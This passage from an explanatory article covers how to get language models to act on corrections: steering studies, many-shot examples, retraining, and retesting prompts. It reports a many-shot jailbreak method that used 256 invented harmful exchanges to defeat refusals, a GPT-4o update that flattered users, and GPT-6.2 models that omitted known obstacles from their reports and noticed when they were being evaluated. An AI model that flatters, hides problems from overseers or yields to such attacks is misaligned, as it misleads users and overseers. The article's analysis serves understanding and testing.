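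Obedience doesn't explain everything. A model can obey a ban on comments and still correct the year the Model S went on sale to 2012, and the researchers counted such silent fixes as corrections. The request for publication-ready text doesn't justify an error either, since someone who plans to publish has more reason to want the right date. Silent fixes are harder when the whole premise is invented, as in a request to compare two products that don't exist. Qwen3.5-9B accepted invented product versions most often, at 68%, but it also accepted 54% of wrong dates, which it could have fixed silently.

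Lack of space doesn't explain it either. Gemini repeated the false claim 40% of the time with a 3,000-word limit, 29% with a 50-word limit, and 15% with no limit.

### Did the model recognise the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the false claim internally but fail to act on it. They examined 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted within a task. The vectors for the claim's words were almost identical in the two cases, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The words' surprisal, a measure of how improbable they were according to the model, had a correlation of 0.96 between the two cases.

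Neither result shows that the model recognised an error, because the vectors would be nearly the same whether or not it had. In the examples the paper prints, the instructions about format and comments mostly come after the claim. Like the note about the word "bank", they come too late to change the vectors for the claim or the surprise measured at those words.

A similarity of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Jain and colleagues found about the same similarity in Gemma-2-9B between activations for entirely different situations. The surprise measure lacks a comparison with true claims, which can also be surprising if they contain rare names or numbers.

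Chen and colleagues also examined the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. In the middle layers, this token's vectors for the plain requests were clearly separate from those for the tasks. Its attention to the false claim in the early layers was about 0.6 times as strong in the tasks as in the plain requests, but in later layers it was at least twice as strong. They conclude that the model attends too little to the claim while computing how to respond, and that the later increase in attention comes too late.

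That may be right, but only one of the two kinds of prompt contains instructions about format and length, which would affect the last token's vector whether or not the model corrected the claim. A better comparison would use two task prompts with the same instructions, one that led to a correction and one that didn't.

Qwen corrected all 134 claims when they appeared alone, which is the best evidence that it had the relevant knowledge. Steering adds some evidence that it could still use that knowledge within the task. The researchers calculated the average difference between the last-token vectors for plain requests and for tasks, using 30 other pairs of prompts, and added it at layer 11 while Qwen wrote. This raised Qwen's correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, compared with 20.5% for an instruction to check the facts. In a trial on 20 claims, Qwen corrected 50% with the same method and 10% with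 a random vector.

The 58.2% includes replies that only expressed doubt about the claim. The steering also reduced Qwen's accuracy on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions from 77.6% to 61.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction rate rose from 39.6% to 53.7%, while the instruction to check facts made no real difference.

A second method located the claim by finding the words that received much more attention in later layers than in early ones, then strengthened the claim's representation in the final layer. With this method, Qwen corrected 32.8% of the claims and Llama corrected 50.0%, without lower MMLU-Pro scores. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen words in Qwen instead, only 10% of the replies in the smaller trial corrected the claim.

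The first method may have worked for another reason. Its vector represents the difference between a request without task instructions and one with them, so adding it may simply make the model behave as if the instructions weren't there. Checking whether the steered replies still followed the requested format and length would help tell the two explanations apart. If they did, and also corrected the claim, the vector would be doing more than making the model less likely to follow instructions.

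## What to do when a correction in the prompt fails

Most people who use a model can't retrain it or steer its activations. They can change what it reads, how long it works and which tools it has, and these changes are cheap enough to try first. Which one to try depends on the cause that the earlier tests point to:

| Likely cause | Remedy | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Reword the correction or move it | The model passes the comprehension check and the error goes away |
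| Distrust | Add a source the model can check, such as a search result | The model accepts true corrections and still rejects false ones from a similar source |
| Strong learned expectation | Add examples | The odds of the right answer rise with each batch of examples |
| Information missing from the input | Change the form of the input | The model succeeds with no other hint |
| Too few steps | Allow written reasoning or code | Changing a step changes the answer |
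| Learned way of responding | Ask in a different form, then retrain | The improvement extends to kinds of question that weren't in the training data |

The other two causes leave users with fewer options. If late layers suppress the right answer, only someone with access to the weights can change them, so a user may have to switch models. If the model has no token for the requested output, such as a seahorse emoji, the user can still ask it to describe a seahorse.

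It is better to try one remedy at a time. If someone rewords a correction, adds ten examples and turns on reasoning all at once, they won't know which change fixed the error, and may keep two that do nothing.

### Reword it, move it or start again

Rewording a correction takes little effort, but a clearer correction often covers fewer cases. "Take the 20% off £120, not £100" is harder to misread than a rule about percentages, but it doesn't help with a coat at a different price. A shop with a whole catalogue would need to keep the general rule or have software fill in the right price each time.

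A tester can check whether the model misread the original correction by giving the old and new wordings to fresh copies of the model and comparing how well they understand each. If they understand both equally well but only the new wording fixes the error, it may work because it reveals more of the answer.

A correction placed before a long document can affect how the model reads the document, but it may be thousands of tokens from the answer. Putting one copy before the document and another after it is a reasonable compromise, and a similar arrangement helped in Wu, Court and Elsner's translation study. The extra copy makes the prompt longer and might lead the model to apply the rule where it doesn't belong.

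If the model has already answered wrongly, editing the original question and asking it in a new conversation is often better than objecting again, because the model may repeat a mistake that is still in the conversation. The user then has to copy over the useful parts of the old conversation without the mistake. To check that the correction helped, a tester can ask the same question without the correction in another new conversation and compare the answers.

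Starting again also lets the user delete an irrelevant number instead of asking the model to ignore it.

### Add many examples

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models examples with reversed labels, such as a positive film review marked "negative". Large models could follow the reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Prompts then had room for relatively few examples.

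An error that persists after five examples in the prompt may be correctable with several hundred. In their 2024 paper *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral, but swapped the meanings of the labels. The model did much worse than with the normal labels when it had only a few examples, but nearly as well when it had many more.

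The same method can override habits that developers want to keep. Also in 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. Several leading models of the time then answered harmful questions they would normally have refused. Training against this increased the number of examples an attacker needed, but each additional example had about as much effect as before, so a long enough prompt still worked.

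Bigelow and colleagues' 2025 formula for the effect of examples gives a rough estimate of the cost of adding them. With α at 0.5, an error with odds of 1,000 to 1 needed about 25 examples. Odds of a million to 1 are twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so they would need four times as many, or about 100. If each example took 200 tokens, every request would be 20,000 tokens longer. Many providers charge less when requests begin with the same text, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the added cost.

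Examples that all have the same answer can replace one default answer with another. If every animal in the examples has five legs, a model may learn to answer "five" regardless of the picture. The set should also include animals with three legs and normal animals, even though the normal ones add no evidence against the usual answer. A tester can check the result on new pictures by plotting the odds of the right answer against the number of examples. The odds should rise for the altered animals without falling for the normal ones.

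These experiments mostly concern labels and ways of answering. For a single fact that has changed, such as who won the last World Cup, one clear sentence from a good source is probably a better use of space than 100 examples.

### Change the input or allow more work

Examples won't help if the model can't get the information it needs, but the user can make that information available by spelling out a word, enlarging part of a picture or typing in the numbers from a chart. This takes work, and the user has to know which detail the model is missing. It can also make the task harder, as alignment marks did for most models on altered illusions.

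An enlarged picture of an animal's legs gives the model more detail, but it also hints that the legs are unusual. To find out whether the model is using the detail or the hint, a tester can enlarge the legs of normal animals too. A model that relies only on the hint will start to miscount the normal legs.

Written reasoning takes time and tokens, and it can lead a model to solve the familiar version of a problem instead of the one in the prompt. Cutting the reasoning short improved one model's results on altered maths problems but worsened them on the originals, so it is a poor default.

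Code is more reliable for exact work such as counting letters, provided there is a safe place to run it. A program that counts the r's in "strawberry" returns 3 however the tokenizer splits the word. But the model still has to copy the word into the program. If the user asks about "strawberrry", with an extra r, and the model corrects the spelling as it writes the program, the program will return 3 instead of 4. It is therefore worth checking the word in the program as well as the count. A quick test is to add another r to the word in the question and see whether the count rises by one.

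### Train the model to use feedback

Retraining is the most demanding remedy. It requires access to the weights or a developer's fine-tuning service, a set of reliable answers, and new tests of everything the model could do before. It also can't remove every cause of error. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces models' cognitive biases to three sources: the text they learn from, features of the architecture such as left-to-right attention, and preference training by biased people. Different preference data might undo a bias that came from preference training, but it won't change the left-to-right attention that prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones.

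If a model ignores many different corrections, training it to use corrections may be better than fixing one error at a time. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023, called *symbol tuning*. They trained models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models had to learn what each label meant from the prompt. The models became much better at following reversed labels, although the training data contained none.

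Training on examples of good corrections doesn't always work. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models trained this way often learned to leave their first answer almost unchanged, or to fix mistakes unlike the ones they made themselves. The researchers instead had Gemini 1.5 Flash practise on its own mistakes, rewarding it for improving between its first and second attempts. Before this training, asking the model to check its work on a set of maths problems lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, the same request raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. When asking for the check, the researchers didn't tell the model whether its first answer was wrong, so it practised reviewing its own work rather than using someone else's comments.

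The same year, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 models to revise programs using outside feedback in the form of test results. When they replaced those results with ones from an unrelated problem, the trained models became much worse at repairing their programs, which is good evidence that the models had been using the content of the feedback.

A model can also learn to accept feedback too readily. In 2025, Tan, Chin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every correction, true or false, so they trained it on both kinds. On safety questions, its accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%, and it also became more receptive to true corrections. Neither prompting nor training the model only to resist improved both its accuracy under misleading persuasion and its receptiveness to true corrections.

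Retraining can fix the cases it covers without fixing all similar ones. When Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's, it also got much better at counting m's but hardly improved at counting a's. A tester should therefore keep whole types of question out of the training data, not just individual questions, and check that skills the training didn't target haven't declined.

### Two repairs at OpenAI

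OpenAI has published accounts of two problems that it tried to reduce with instructions. In the first, it soon replaced the model as well.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a GPT-4o update. The updated model, released over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

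OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreement. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and they missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

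The rollback was fast because OpenAI already had the older weights and didn't need to retrain, but it presumably also removed whatever the update had improved. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised longer-term changes to both training and system prompts, so it hadn't given up on instructions.

The second case dates from November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave obstacles they knew about out of their reports. For example, a model might report on a task without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

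The omissions may have been easier to correct than the sycophancy because of how the instructions were written, rather than because of the errors themselves. An instruction to list anything that blocked the work is specific, and someone can check whether the model followed it, while "Don't flatter the user" is vague and applies to every sentence of every conversation. This explanation would fit results from other models, where general instructions against sycophancy had little effect and rephrasing the user's statement as a question worked better.

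The two cases can't establish this, though. OpenAI started the rollback less than a day after changing GPT-4o's system prompt, and didn't report in its accounts how much the change reduced sycophancy. The change may have worked fairly well, and OpenAI would still have had good reasons to switch to the better version it had ready. The models are also 18 months apart, and their developers may have trained them quite differently to follow instructions.

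Some of the omissions might come simply from brevity, not from a tendency to hide problems. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default, and a shorter report leaves less room to mention a missing file. Comparing reports of a fixed length, with and without the instruction to list obstacles, would help separate the two causes.

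A controlled test of the GPT-4o repair would run the same conversations through both versions of the model, each with the old and the new system prompt. Suppose that with the old prompt, the older version flattered users in 10% of conversations and the updated version in 40%, and that the new prompt lowered the updated version's rate to 20%. The new prompt would then have removed 20 of the 30 percentage points that the update added. The test would also need conversations in which the user was right or deserved praise, because otherwise a prompt that made the model disagree with everyone would look like a success.

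The Codex instructions need the opposite check, on tasks where nothing went wrong, because a model might invent obstacles to satisfy them and so replace one false report with another. Mowshowitz also relays that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model follows the instructions more carefully when it recognises a test, the result will overstate how well they work in ordinary use.

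### Retest the prompt that worked

A prompt that fixes every error its author tested may still fail on a new one. Song and colleagues note that cognitive biases that a remedy has reduced in one setting often return when the context changes.

Choosing the best of many prompts makes this worse. Suppose someone tries 20 wordings on the same 20 errors, and each wording has an even chance of fixing any given error. The luckiest wording will typically fix about 14 of them, or 70%. On new errors, it will fix only about half.

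The retest should use questions that weren't used to choose the prompt, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen it. The questions should vary in names, numbers and phrasing, and include some where it is less obvious that the correction applies. If a prompt succeeds on all 30 new questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without a failure.

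Long conversations need a separate test, because a correction that works in the first reply may not work in the fiftieth. Song and colleagues describe *proactive interference*, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later updates, and report that it affects models much more than people. A tester can give the correction at the start, continue with ordinary work, and ask the test question after 5, 20 and 50 turns. In another set of conversations, the tester should mention the outdated fact several times before correcting it. The tester should also run each conversation without the correction, since length alone can change the answers. In its first account of the GPT-4o problem, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

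A correction included in every prompt can spoil more answers than it fixes. Suppose a model makes a certain error in 20 of every 1,000 requests, and a warning fixes half of these errors but spoils 3% of the 980 correct answers. The warning fixes 10 errors and causes about 29, even though a test on the original errors would show a 50% success rate. Software that adds the warning only to relevant requests would avoid much of this damage.

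Old corrections also need retesting when the model changes. Southern reports that OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise", because an instruction written for a wordier model might now make the answers too short. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* likewise advises developers to review their standing instructions to avoid bloating the context. The simplest test is to remove each correction in turn and rerun the questions whose answers it was meant to fix. If the new model answers them correctly without it, developers can delete the correction.
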